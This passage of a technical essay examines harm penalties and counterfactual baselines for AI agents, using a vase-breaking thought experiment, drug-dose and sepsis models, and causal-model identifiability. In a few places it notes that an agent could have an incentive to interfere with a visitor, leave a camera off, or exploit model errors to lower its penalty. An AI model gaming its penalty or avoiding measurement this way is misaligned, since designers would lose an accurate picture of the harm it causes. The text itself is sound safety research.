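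Harm-penalized utility is never strictly harmful if λ is positive. If another action had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, it would have a higher V, so the agent would choose it instead. But this guarantee assumes that the agent calculates harm with the correct causal model of the new environment. In the exchange described above, the agent could not detect the change from the survival rates. The theorem also proves that a damaging change exists but does not show that such changes are common.

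### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues measured the size of the effect in a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The model comes from a meta-analysis of randomized trials and predicts how much a daily dose reduces the severity of a patient's symptoms. They took the reduction as the utility and a dose of zero as the default, so a dose harms patients who would have done better without the drug.

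The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Close to the maximum, small gains in the average effect came with large increases in harm. A lower dose could halve the expected harm while reducing the average effect by 0.2%, and an even lower dose could remove 90% of the harm while reducing the average effect by 2%.

They also tried an objective that subtracts a multiple of the variance. In the original model, higher doses make outcomes more variable, so this objective also led to lower doses and less harm. Then they changed the model so that outcomes varied widely among untreated patients and the drug made them more uniform. The variance penalty now led to doses that were both less effective and more harmful than the dose with the greatest average effect.

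All these figures come from a model, not from observing patients. The harm figures also rely on the model's assumption about how the same patient would have responded to a different dose. A trial that gives each patient one dose can't check that assumption.

### A harm penalty as an impact penalty

Harm-penalized utility is an impact penalty with a counterfactual baseline. The default action is the baseline policy, λ is the weight, and lost utility is the deviation measure. In the visitor's room, if an intact vase is worth 1 and a broken one 0, expected harm equals the penalty for losses with shared noise, which is 0.09 for Swap and 0 for the other two policies. Penalizing expected harm alone therefore gives no incentive to interfere.

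The main difference is that the harm formula needs the person's utility function, which an impact penalty was supposed to do without. One could instead average the loss over many auxiliary reward functions. This would be a version of attainable utility that counts only losses and compares within each run.

A single utility function also lets gains offset losses. If a robot breaks a vase while cooking an excellent dinner, its owner may be better off overall. If so, the robot has done no harm by this definition. Breaking the vase is still a side effect, and averaging over auxiliary rewards would register it, because the dinner can't offset the loss in a reward function that depends only on the vase.

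Turner and colleagues penalized gains as well as losses, which helped protect against an agent avoiding shutdown. Counting only losses gives up that protection. Because the agent also tries to maximize U, a harm-averse agent that cares about the vase will guard it. Guard scores 1, doing nothing scores 0.9, and Swap scores 0.9 − 0.09λ. Krakovna and colleagues would class guarding the vase as interference with the visitor, while the harm formula counts it as a benefit.

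### When something else would have caused the damage

Suppose the agent smashes the vase one second before the visitor would have knocked it over. The vase would have broken anyway, so under the counterfactual comparative account, the agent did no harm. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use the philosopher Ben Bradley's example, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him, but it seems absurd to say that the heart attack did him no harm. In a more realistic case, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy.

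Their solution is to ask what actually caused the outcome. Taking action a rather than a′ is an *actual cause* of an outcome if a′ would have led to a different outcome with some other facts held as they really were. In Batman's case, the fact held fixed is that the cannonball did not kill him, since he was already dead. Given that fact, he would have lived if he had not had the heart attack.

An action harms someone if the person's utility is below a *default utility*, the level they could reasonably expect, and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. The default utility separates harming people from failing to benefit them. If Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he might have been but no worse off than he could reasonably expect. A waiter who gets no tip is below the default in the United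 States but not in a country without tipping.

*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same authors, applies the definition to the two treatments, with survival as the default. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients who die on it, including those whom the disease would have killed, because the treatment killed them first. Treatment 1 also leaves 20% of patients dead, but only four fifths of these would have survived on treatment 2, so it harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients, which is still less than treatment 2 but no longer zero.

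Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative because they reject "no treatment" as the default. They object that, under that default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, so it does better than one that gives treatment 2. This is a good objection to minimizing harm alone, but it has less force against harm-penalized utility, which is higher for treatment 2 than for no treatment unless λ exceeds 3.

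Meeting this objection would make an impact penalty worse, because it would penalize doing nothing, which is supposed to have no penalty. In the visitor's room, suppose the default utility is that of an intact vase. Swap then causes harm in 10% of runs, not 9%, because the definition also counts the 1% in which the agent smashes a vase that the visitor would have broken. But doing nothing also causes harm in 10% of runs, since the agent could have guarded the vase and didn't. The agent can reduce the penalty to zero by stopping the visitor, so this penalty gives it an incentive to interfere.

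If the designer instead sets the default utility in each run to what inaction would have produced, doing nothing again scores 0, but so does the pre-emptive smashing. A third option keeps the intact vase as the default but compares the agent's action only with doing nothing. Doing nothing and Guard then both score 0 and Swap scores 0.10, which seems right for side effects. Richens and colleagues reach similar verdicts by leaving out the part of the agent's effect that runs through other people. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues give no principle for choosing which parts to leave out.

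Holding facts fixed can also produce strange results. Richens and colleagues give the example of a drowning soldier whom an officer could swim out to rescue. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. Yet if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of the death and as a harm.

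Using a default utility can also fail to identify harm. Suppose that Bob has $1,000, Alice steals $100 from him, and Eve feels sorry for him and gives him $100. If Bob's default is the $1,000 he started with, he ends up at his default, so by this measure Alice did not harm him. A counterfactual comparison of Bob's final wealth gives the same answer, because Eve would have kept her money if Alice had not stolen his. To identify the theft as harmful, both approaches must separate Alice's act from Eve's response.

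Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about defaults. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob, less severely than hitting the stationary car would have. On their definition, the self-driving car harmed Bob, since he could expect to arrive uninjured, but did not *strictly* harm him, since the alternative was worse. Bob says the car should have alerted him because he could have avoided both obstacles. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him. The two sides therefore disagree about which options to include, and the definition doesn't settle that.

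### Whether decisions should depend on harm

Both definitions of harm assume that an agent should care about counterfactual or causal facts beyond the outcomes. Dawid and Senn reject this assumption. They argue mainly against Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who want doctors to consider both the probability of benefit, that a patient would recover with treatment but not without it, and the probability of harm, that the patient would recover without treatment but not with it. The average effect of the treatment is the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm.

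*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) points out that weighing harm more heavily than benefit, as Mueller and Pearl suggest, amounts to maximizing harm-penalized utility. It also gives the largest harm aversion at which treatment is justified, which is the average effect divided by the highest harm rate the evidence allows.

In an example that Dawid and Senn take from Mueller and Pearl, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. The women have a 28% probability of benefit and no probability of harm, while the men have a 49% probability of benefit and a 21% probability of harm. A doctor who applies "first, do no harm" by requiring the benefit to be more than three times the harm will treat the women but not the men, since 0.49 is less than 0.63. Only 21% of the men then recover, when 49% would have with treatment. Treating the men is justified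 only if the harm aversion λ is at most 0.28/0.21, or about 1.3, and the doctor's rule corresponds to λ = 2.

Dawid and Senn doubt that a rule that leads to so many fewer recoveries can be ethical. They want the doctor to choose the option with the higher recovery rate, given everything known about the patient. No other rule that uses the same information leads to more recoveries.

In this example, all the men whom treatment would harm are among the 30% who would decline it if asked. When the men choose for themselves, 70% recover, far more than if all or none were treated. Dawid and Senn agree that a doctor who knows what a man wants should follow his wishes, because the recovery rates differ once those wishes are known. The 21% harm rate is a useful sign that the doctor is missing information, even for someone who gives harm no weight in the decision itself.

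Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud make this connection precise in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*. Records of what patients choose for themselves can raise the lowest harm rate consistent with trial data. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this happens exactly when the treatment's average effect has opposite signs among patients who choose it and patients who don't. In that case, a doctor who only wants more recoveries can also get more of them by asking patients what they would choose.

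The real disagreement concerns information that nobody can get. With the two treatments for the deadly disease, the doctor can't tell who is robust or allergic. The survival rates are equal, so choosing treatment 1 causes no extra deaths, and harm only breaks the tie. But if a better version of treatment 2 cures 82% and kills 18%, its expected harm is 0.09. A doctor with a harm aversion above about 0.22 still chooses treatment 1, and two more patients in every hundred die. Any positive harm aversion will lead to extra deaths in some case. A defender has to hold that killing nine people who would have lived is worse than letting eleven others die, for reasons other than the number of deaths.

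Sarvet and Stensrud question that asymmetry. Withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a patient it would save. Harm aversion gives more weight to the life saved by withholding the drug, which amounts to treating acts as worse than omissions. Sarvet and Stensrud also doubt that medical ethics requires this. When two treatments have the same average results, doctors can meet the standard of care with either, although each might kill some patients whom the other would have saved.

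Sarvet and Stensrud define *interventionist harm* as an alternative to counterfactual harm. A doctor who treats a patient causes interventionist harm if the patient's expected utility, given the relevant features known beforehand, is lower with treatment than without it. Experiments can measure this. Nobody can directly check how much counterfactual harm a policy did, because we normally can't observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud say that they promote neither approach, though most of the difficulties they list apply to the counterfactual one.

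### What each side concludes about Swap

Dawid and Senn's rule would rank Guard first, because it gives the best chance of an intact vase, and would rank Swap and doing nothing equally. Mueller and Pearl would assign Swap a 9% probability of benefit and a 9% probability of harm, so they would prefer doing nothing if they weighted harm even slightly more than benefit. The definitions of harm compare as follows, with an intact vase worth 1.

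| Definition of harm | Do nothing | Guard | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventionist, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Actual causation, intact vase as the default | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The zero for Swap in the first row depends on the agent's ignorance. If a camera shows the agent in advance whether this visitor will knock the vase over, the agent knows in 90% of runs that the vase is safe. In those runs, Swap lowers the vase's chance of survival from 1 to 0.9, an interventionist harm of 0.1. Averaged over all runs, the harm is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the same as the counterfactual figure.

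So the first two rows match when the agent can foresee the random outcomes. Otherwise, interventionist harm omits damage that the agent could have discovered by looking. A penalty based on interventionist harm could give an agent a reason to leave the camera off, since the agent would be penalized for Swap only if it knew which visitors were careful. The counterfactual penalty for Swap is 0.09 with or without the camera, so leaving the camera off doesn't reduce it.

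### What behaviour reveals about expected harm

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an agent's behaviour alone doesn't determine what harm it expects from its actions, so watching an agent isn't enough to check that it avoids counterfactual harm. They derive bounds on an agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about harm, from quantities that an observer can estimate.

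They assume that the agent acts as if it had an internal structural causal model and chose whatever the model predicts will give the most utility. A "belief" is any probability that follows from the model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of each available decision in the environment where the observer watches it. These assumptions make the observer's task easier, since a real agent's model may be wrong.

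Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure affects their recovery. The AI knows exactly how each treatment affects both blood pressure and recovery. It must then treat patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on everything the observer has seen. In one, the first treatment helps 20% of these patients and the second helps 80%. In the other, the first helps 80% and the second helps 40%, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

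The observations still narrow the range of the second treatment's possible advantage from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8, across all the models that fit them. An observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative is better in every model that fits the observations. Ruling out a decision is easier when the new conditions resemble ones that were common during the observations.

Harm is harder to determine than the result of a new intervention, because it depends on how two possible outcomes for the same patient are related. An agent that knows only the three survival rates for the deadly disease (50% untreated and 80% on either treatment) could have a model in which treatment 2 harms nobody, or one in which it harms 20% of patients. If the agent maximizes survival, it will behave the same way with either model. Even a consistent preference for treatment 1 would not show that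 the agent is averse to harm, because the preference could also come from a factual objective that happens to penalize treatment 2.

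## Why data cannot settle the counterfactual baseline

Counting broken vases shows only that the vase breaks in 10% of runs when the agent does nothing and in 10% of runs under Swap. It cannot show that in 9% of runs Swap breaks a vase that would otherwise have survived. The 9% figure follows from an assumption in the structural model of the visitor's room, that the agent's random device is independent of the visitor.

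Let q be the share of runs in which Swap breaks a vase that would have survived. The two counts then fix the other shares:

| | Would survive under inaction | Would break under inaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks under Swap | q | 0.1 − q | 0.1 |
| Survives under Swap | 0.9 − q | q | 0.9 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

None of these shares can be negative, so q can be anything from 0 to 0.1. Choosing q means choosing a *coupling*, a rule that pairs the random outcomes of one action with those of another.

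Two structural models give the two extremes. In both, the noise U is uniform between 0 and 1.

- *Aligned.* The vase breaks when U < 0.1, whether the agent does nothing or follows Swap.
- *Opposed.* If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks when U < 0.1. If it follows Swap, the vase breaks when U ≥ 0.9.

Both models predict that 10% of vases break under each policy. In the aligned model, every vase that Swap breaks would have broken anyway, so q = 0. In the opposed model, they would all have survived, so q = 0.1.

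A quantity is *identified* if one can compute it from the data and the stated assumptions. Shpitser and Pearl (2012) point out in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that two models that agree on all the data but disagree about a quantity are enough to prove that it is not identified. The obstacle to identifying counterfactuals is that no experiment can both give a person a treatment and withhold it. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a driving agent can learn by trial how often hard braking avoids an accident, but not whether it prevented an accident on a particular occasion.

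Data can identify some counterfactual averages. In the clinic described earlier, 40% of patients would recover if everybody got treatment 0. The doctor gave it only to the oldest fifth, none of whom recovered, so all the recoveries would come from the other four fifths, who got treatment 1. Their recovery rate on treatment 0 would have been 0.4/0.8, or 50%. Shpitser and Pearl note that this calculation works whenever there are two possible treatments. But it gives only one average for everyone who got treatment 1, and a counterfactual baseline requires separate averages for those who recovered and those who did not.

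### How much the probabilities leave open

Suppose the vase breaks with probability a if the agent acts and b if it does nothing. Then the share of runs in which the action breaks a vase that would otherwise have survived is between max(0, a − b) and min(a, 1 − b). If a is 30% and b is 10%, the share is between 20% and 30%, so the data establish most of the damage. The width of the range equals the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b. If the vase is never at risk without the agent, b is 0 and the share is exactly a. If both probabilities are 50%, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

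For a single recorded run, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive a similar formula. Let p be the probability of what actually happened, and let p̃ be the probability of some other outcome under a different action. Without further assumptions, the chance that the different action would have led to that outcome in this run lies between

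max(0, (p̃ − (1 − p))/p) and min(1, p̃/p).

For a vase that broke under Swap, p is 0.1, and the probability p̃ that a vase survives inaction is 0.9. The formula gives a range from 0 to 1, so the data cannot rule out any value of the counterfactual probability for a particular broken vase.

The same formula shows how much the answers for the two patients in the clinic depended on the model. Anna did not recover on treatment 1, an outcome with probability 0.7, and treatment 0 has a recovery rate of 0.4. These probabilities alone put the chance that she would have recovered on treatment 0 between 14% and 57%, and the model gave 14%. For Ben, who did recover on treatment 1, they allow any chance from 0 to 100%, and the model gave 100%.

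More data would not narrow these ranges, because they are calculated as if the probabilities were known exactly. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) use an experiment to separate statistical uncertainty from causal uncertainty. They recorded runs of a poor policy in a simulated grid world and estimated how much reward a better policy would have earned in the same runs. The better policy's true average reward is 333. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates over all the causal models they allowed, averaged over 100 recorded runs.

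| Simulated paths used to learn the probabilities | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

A hundred times as much data cuts the width of the range from 215 to 148. Perfect knowledge of the probabilities would only cut it to 138, and that remaining width comes from not knowing the causal model. Dropping the two assumptions described below, which rule out some of the models, could widen these ranges but not narrow them.

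### Mechanisms with the same inputs

Shpitser and Pearl prove a rule that removes much of the ambiguity. A variable has the same value in two worlds if the same function, whatever it is, computes it from the same noise and from inputs with the same values. *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid*, a 2022 guide to software for such problems, applies the rule to one of Shpitser and Pearl's examples, in which a patient takes two drugs. It treats a symptom that depends only on the second drug as the same variable in every world where the dose of that drug is the same, so imagining a different dose of the first drug doesn't change the symptom.

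In an MDP, the rule means that repeating the recorded action in the recorded state with the same noise must give the recorded outcome. Lally and colleagues prove that this holds in every causal model, so fixing the seed removes the interference incentive whichever model the designer picks.

The rule is of little further use in an ordinary MDP, because a single function computes the whole next state from the whole present state and the action. Suppose the agent takes one step to the left while the visitor crosses the far side of the room, and the vase still breaks in 10% of runs. Stepping left is a different action from the no-op, so the function may use the noise differently, and the opposed model fits the step as well as it fits Swap. In that model, each vase the visitor breaks after the agent steps left would have survived if the agent had stood still, even though anyone watching would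 blame the visitor every time.

The vase breaks 10% of the time whether the agent does nothing, takes the step or uses Swap. A penalty computed only from how often the vase breaks must therefore treat the two actions alike, although the step is harmless and Swap involves smashing vases.

A *factored* model avoids this by giving each part of the room its own function:

- the agent's position depends on its previous position and its action;
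- V, which is 1 if the visitor is about to knock the vase over, depends only on the visitor's noise U₁;
- the vase breaks if V = 1 and the agent is not blocking the visitor, or if the agent smashes it.

Neither the step nor Swap changes anything that V depends on, so V is the same in both worlds under every function for V. The step therefore makes no difference to the vase in any run, so its penalty is zero. In 9% of runs, Swap still breaks a vase that would have survived, because the agent's device is independent of the visitor. The designer can test this independence by running the device while the agent stands still and checking whether the device comes up 1 more often when the visitor knocks the vase over.

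This solution leaves the agent's position out of the function for V, which assumes that the position makes no difference to V in any individual run. Data can refute this assumption if visitors break more vases when the agent stands on the left, but equal rates cannot confirm it, because the agent might distract some visitors from the left and an equal number of others from the right. The assumption has to be supported by knowledge of the room, such as knowing that a screen hides the agent from the visitor. People often have such knowledge about ordinary surroundings, and they need much less of it than a complete causal model would require. But if the visitor can see the agent and walks around it, the inputs differ between the two worlds and the pairing is arbitrary again.

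Measurement can also help by revealing what was previously treated as noise. With the camera that shows in advance which visitors will knock the vase over, we can calculate the 9% from observed rates, without any assumption about pairing. Similarly, if age determines who recovers at the clinic, its records can show this, and the answers about Anna and Ben are then based on evidence.

### Monotonicity

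If neither measurement nor a factored model determines the pairing, a designer has to assume one. The oldest such assumption, *monotonicity*, applies to outcomes with two possible values. Under monotonicity, an action that makes an outcome more likely on average never prevents it in any individual case. For example, if a treatment is known to raise the survival rate, a doctor who assumes monotonicity concludes that it kills nobody who would have lived without it.

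Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, write this as a threshold. The outcome occurs when U ≤ g, where U is uniform between 0 and 1 and g is the probability of the outcome under the chosen action. Changing the action moves the threshold, so cases can only switch in one direction. This model can match any pair of outcome probabilities for two actions, and it fully determines how the outcomes under one action pair with those under the other. The clinic's model has the same form.

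Assuming monotonicity prevents an impact penalty from detecting Swap. Inaction and Swap have the same probability of breaking the vase, so their thresholds are equal, and in every run the vase either breaks under both or survives under both. This is the aligned model, in which Swap is harmless. In general, with two outcomes, monotonicity makes the share of mismatched runs equal to the difference between the two probabilities, which is the total variation distance and the smallest share any pairing can produce. A designer who adopts a counterfactual baseline to detect Swap and then assumes monotonicity is therefore comparing distributions again. In the deadly disease example, the same assumption would rule out in advance that treatment 2 kills anyone who would have recovered untreated.

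### The Gumbel-max model

States usually have more than two possible values, so a threshold is not enough. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, the action taken leads to four outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the alternative leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. One can lay the outcomes end to end as intervals between 0 and 1, draw U, and take the outcome whose interval contains it. If outcome 2 occurred, U was between 0.25 and 0.5. The alternative would then have led to outcome 3 if the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but to outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, and no data can favour one order over the other.

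Outcome 3 is an odd answer, because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 just as likely. Oberst and Sontag propose *counterfactual stability* to exclude such answers. Under this condition, if outcome i occurred, a different action could have led to another outcome j only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. With two outcomes, this implies monotonicity.

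They then construct a model that satisfies the condition. For each possible outcome, the model draws a separate noise value from the Gumbel distribution by computing −log(−log u) for a uniform random number u. It adds this value to the logarithm of the outcome's probability, and the outcome with the highest total occurs. Statisticians have long used this procedure because it produces every outcome with the right probability. To answer a counterfactual question, one draws noise values consistent with what happened, replaces the probabilities with those of the other action, and again takes the highest total. A different outcome can now have the highest total only if its probability has risen relative to that of the observed outcome.

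Oberst and Sontag built a tool for finding faults in treatment policies and tested it on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis. They hid the patients' glucose levels from the learned model. Standard methods rated a new policy above the doctors' policy, although the new one was worse. The counterfactual estimates were just as optimistic because they used the same faulty model. But they also identified patients who had died and who, according to the model, would have lived under the new policy. From one such patient's full record, a reviewer could see that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. A doctor with a medical chart can catch a wrong counterfactual this way, but an agent trained on a penalty gets no such correction and will exploit errors that lower its penalty.

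Lally and colleagues found that the Gumbel-max model can give strange answers too. In their example, a system in state 0 moves to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and in the recorded run it moved to state 1. If it had started in state 1 instead, it would normally have moved to state 0 or 2 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max model changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, making state 2 more likely because the system did not move there in the recorded run, when it could have.

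*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that raises a more serious problem for impact penalties. If the action taken and the alternative have no possible next state in common, a Gumbel-max counterfactual has the same distribution as an intervention. The recorded run then carries no information about the alternative, because each next state has its own noise value. Kazemi and colleagues worry about this mainly in long runs, where the actual and counterfactual paths diverge, but a single step is enough. If the state includes the agent's position, stepping left and standing still never lead to the same state. The model therefore draws a new visitor for the counterfactual, which makes the counterfactual baseline an independently sampled one.

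The table gives the share of runs in which the vase breaks but would have survived under inaction, for four ways of modelling the room. It assumes that Swap leaves the agent on a different square from where it started.

| Model of the room | Step to the left | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Breakage rates only, any pairing allowed | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Gumbel-max, state records only the vase | 0 | 0 |
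| Gumbel-max, state also records the agent's position | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Separate functions for visitor, agent and device | 0 | 0.09 |

Only the factored model distinguishes the two actions. The third row also brings back the incentive to guard the vase, which arises whenever the visitor is drawn separately.

### Noise monotonicity

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use a different assumption, *noise monotonicity*, for environments with several agents. The modeler orders the possible values of each variable and assumes that a higher noise value never leads to a lower value of the variable. This amounts to the method of laying intervals end to end, with the order fixed in advance. Every MDP fits the assumption, so it does not restrict predictions of what actions do. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge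 that it limits which counterfactuals the model can express.

In one of their simulated cases, a clinician follows an AI's advice to put a sepsis patient on mechanical ventilation, and the treatment fails. They estimate an 82% probability that treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had overruled the AI and given a drug to raise blood pressure. That number depends on the order in which the states are listed as well as on the transition probabilities. Suppose the states of the visitor's room are listed as "left, intact; left, broken; right, intact; right, broken". Stepping left then has no effect on the vase. Exchanging the last two entries produces the opposed model, in which the agent gets the blame for every vase that breaks after it has stepped left. A patient's blood pressure has a natural order from low to high, but the complete states of a room usually don't.

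Their model gives each agent its own noise, separate from the environment's. If the visitor counts as an agent, the model is therefore partly factored, and the visitor's noise cannot mix with the vase's. Everything else in the environment still shares one function and one noise variable per step.

### Keeping every model

One can compute the answer for every pairing instead of choosing one. Lally and colleagues treat each value of the noise as a lookup table listing the next state for every combination of state and action. With two states and two actions there are 2⁴ = 16 such tables, and with ten states and four actions there are 10⁴⁰. A causal model assigns a probability to each table, and it fits the MDP if these probabilities add up to the right transition probabilities. Searching all such models directly is feasible only for tiny examples, but Lally and colleagues prove that short formulas,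 including the one used above for Anna and Ben, give the highest and lowest counterfactual probabilities. Computing these ranges was 4 to 250 times as fast as using the Gumbel-max model on the same problems.

The ranges are often too wide to be useful, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and *counterfactual monotonicity*. The second requires that observing an outcome never makes it less likely in the counterfactual world, and never makes any outcome that could have occurred instead more likely there. This restores the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 in the example with three states. In most of their test environments, the assumptions made little difference to the average width of the ranges, which fell from 0.646 to 0.552 in a very random grid world and from 0.140 to 0.138 in a simulation of sepsis. They can still be decisive in a particular case. If the state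 records only the vase, the range for Swap is 0 to 0.10 without them and exactly 0 with them.

Lally and colleagues also computed policies that do as well as possible under the least favourable causal model. Over 100 recorded runs of the sepsis simulation, the worst-case reward of these policies averaged 1,660, against −85 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. Lally and colleagues' policies were bound to score higher, since they maximize worst-case reward, but the size of the gap shows that a policy can look good under one causal model and do badly under another that fits the same data equally well.

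A designer could likewise base an impact penalty on the highest damage that any model allows. Doing nothing would still carry no penalty, because it has the same inputs as the baseline. But if a single function covers the whole state, the step to the left gets the same penalty as Swap, 0.10. In a building with a hundred such rooms, one step could count as breaking ten vases, which would deter the agent from almost any movement. Using the lowest damage would remove the penalty for Swap. The method is more promising in a factored model, where the range covers only those mechanisms whose inputs the agent has changed.

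### Learning with an assumed correlation

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train agents with a penalty for counterfactual harm and make the unidentified part explicit. Where Richens and colleagues measured lost utility, Li and colleagues mainly count how often an action leaves someone worse off. For an action a that does better on average than a reference action a′, the *harm rate* in state x is

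HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

where Y(a) and Y(a′) are the outcomes the same individual would have under each action. The agent's reward at each step is the outcome minus β · HR.

The motivating example has four imaginary patients who need treatment twice. Operating on all of them both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Operating only the first time gives a total of 29 and halves the harm rate to one quarter.

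To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues use a *copula*, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. Theirs treats the two outcomes as normally distributed with correlation ρ, which gives

HR = Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

Here r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under a, r′ and σ′ are those under a′, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Data can provide both means and both standard deviations, but not ρ.

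Suppose that a is better than a′ by 1 on average and that both variances are 1. The formula becomes Φ(−1/√(2 − 2ρ)), with these results:

| ρ | Harm rate | Penalty with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.06 |
| 0 | 24% | 1.20 |
| −0.9 | 30% | 1.52 |

With β = 5, an agent that looks only one step ahead chooses a if ρ is 0.9, because the penalty is far smaller than the advantage of 1. If ρ is 0, the penalty exceeds the advantage and the agent chooses a′, even though the data are the same. Considering only this family of copulas also understates the uncertainty, since other ways of joining the same two normal distributions allow any harm rate from 0 to about 62%.

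The learning algorithm first estimates the means and variances from recorded data, inserts them into the formula with the chosen ρ to estimate the harm rate, and subtracts β times that rate from every recorded outcome. It then trains on the adjusted data with fitted Q-iteration, a standard method that repeatedly re-estimates the long-run value of each action. Li and colleagues prove that with enough data, and under some technical conditions, the learned policy comes close to the best one for this objective in both outcomes and harm. One condition is that the estimated harm rate approaches the true one, which we can't expect if ρ is wrong.

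In simulations with a simple linear environment, a policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 2.30 and an average harm of 0.126, here measured as the size of the loss. With β = 0.1, the outcome fell only to 2.26 while harm fell to 0.070. With β = 0.5, the figures were 1.71 and 0.043. Raising β to 0.9 did not reduce harm further, and it lowered the outcome to 0.98, below the 1.55 of a policy that chose at random.

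These simulations used ρ = 1, so the same noise affects an individual's outcome under either action. The noise also had the same variance under both actions, so it cancels out when the outcomes are compared. An action then harms an individual exactly when its expected immediate outcome is lower than the other action's, and this can be estimated from ordinary data. The simulations therefore test whether the algorithm trades outcomes against harm as intended, but they don't address the part of the problem that data cannot identify.

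Li and colleagues varied ρ in their second test, on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible combinations of drugs. Ignoring harm gave an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With β = 5, the harm-averse policies had these results:

| Assumed ρ | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.09 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 5.25 | 11.3% |

The harm rate fell by more than half at every ρ, while the outcome worsened by roughly 15%. The comparison policies cast doubt on whether this shows that the choice of ρ hardly matters. The policy that ignored harm, a random policy and the recorded treatments each have the same reported harm rate, to three decimals, at all three values of ρ. But according to the formula, a fixed policy's harm rate should change with ρ unless the two actions have equal average outcomes. The results therefore seem to show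 how the assumed ρ changes what the agent learns, and they give no range for how many patients any one of these policies would harm.

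## Whether there is a fact about what chance would have done

Li and colleagues had to choose the correlation ρ because no data could determine it. The correlation may have a true value that nobody can measure, or it may have no true value because a chance event that never took place has no outcome. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about this, and their positions lead to different baselines.

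A counterfactual baseline that consists of one definite state rests on three premises:

- *Independence.* Chance events that the agent's choice does not affect would have turned out the same way.
- *Uniqueness.* Chance events that the choice does affect would have had one particular outcome.
- *Relevance.* That outcome should count even if no experiment could reveal it.

### Morgenbesser's coin

The usual test of independence is a puzzle from Sidney Morgenbesser. In *Morgenbesser's Coin*, Loewenstein describes a gambler, Lucky, who has no causal connection with the mechanism that tosses a fair coin. Lucky declines to bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. Most philosophers agree that if Lucky had bet on heads, he would have won. Similarly, someone who misses a flight that later crashes will say they would have died on it.

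Ahmed explains in *Out of the Closet* that such cases matter because they seem to refute a simple theory that equates our confidence in a counterfactual with an earlier conditional probability. Before the toss, Lucky's chance of winning if he bet was 50%, but after seeing heads we are certain that he would have won.

Now suppose Lucky would have had to toss the coin himself to place the bet. His toss would have had a different force and spin, so we can say only that he might have won. In the original case, we keep the actual result because betting would not have affected the toss.

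Statistical independence is not enough to justify this. *Counterfactuals thick and thin*, a post on the online forum *LessWrong*, discusses a person who guesses how a coin will land. Suppose the person guesses heads and the coin lands tails. If we keep the coin's result fixed, the person would have been right if they had guessed tails. If we instead keep the mismatch between the guess and the result fixed, the coin would have landed heads if the person had guessed tails. With a fair coin, both the result and the mismatch are statistically independent of the guess, but only the result is causally independent of it. Schaffer (2004), in *counterfactuals, causal independence*, argues for keeping causally independent facts fixed.

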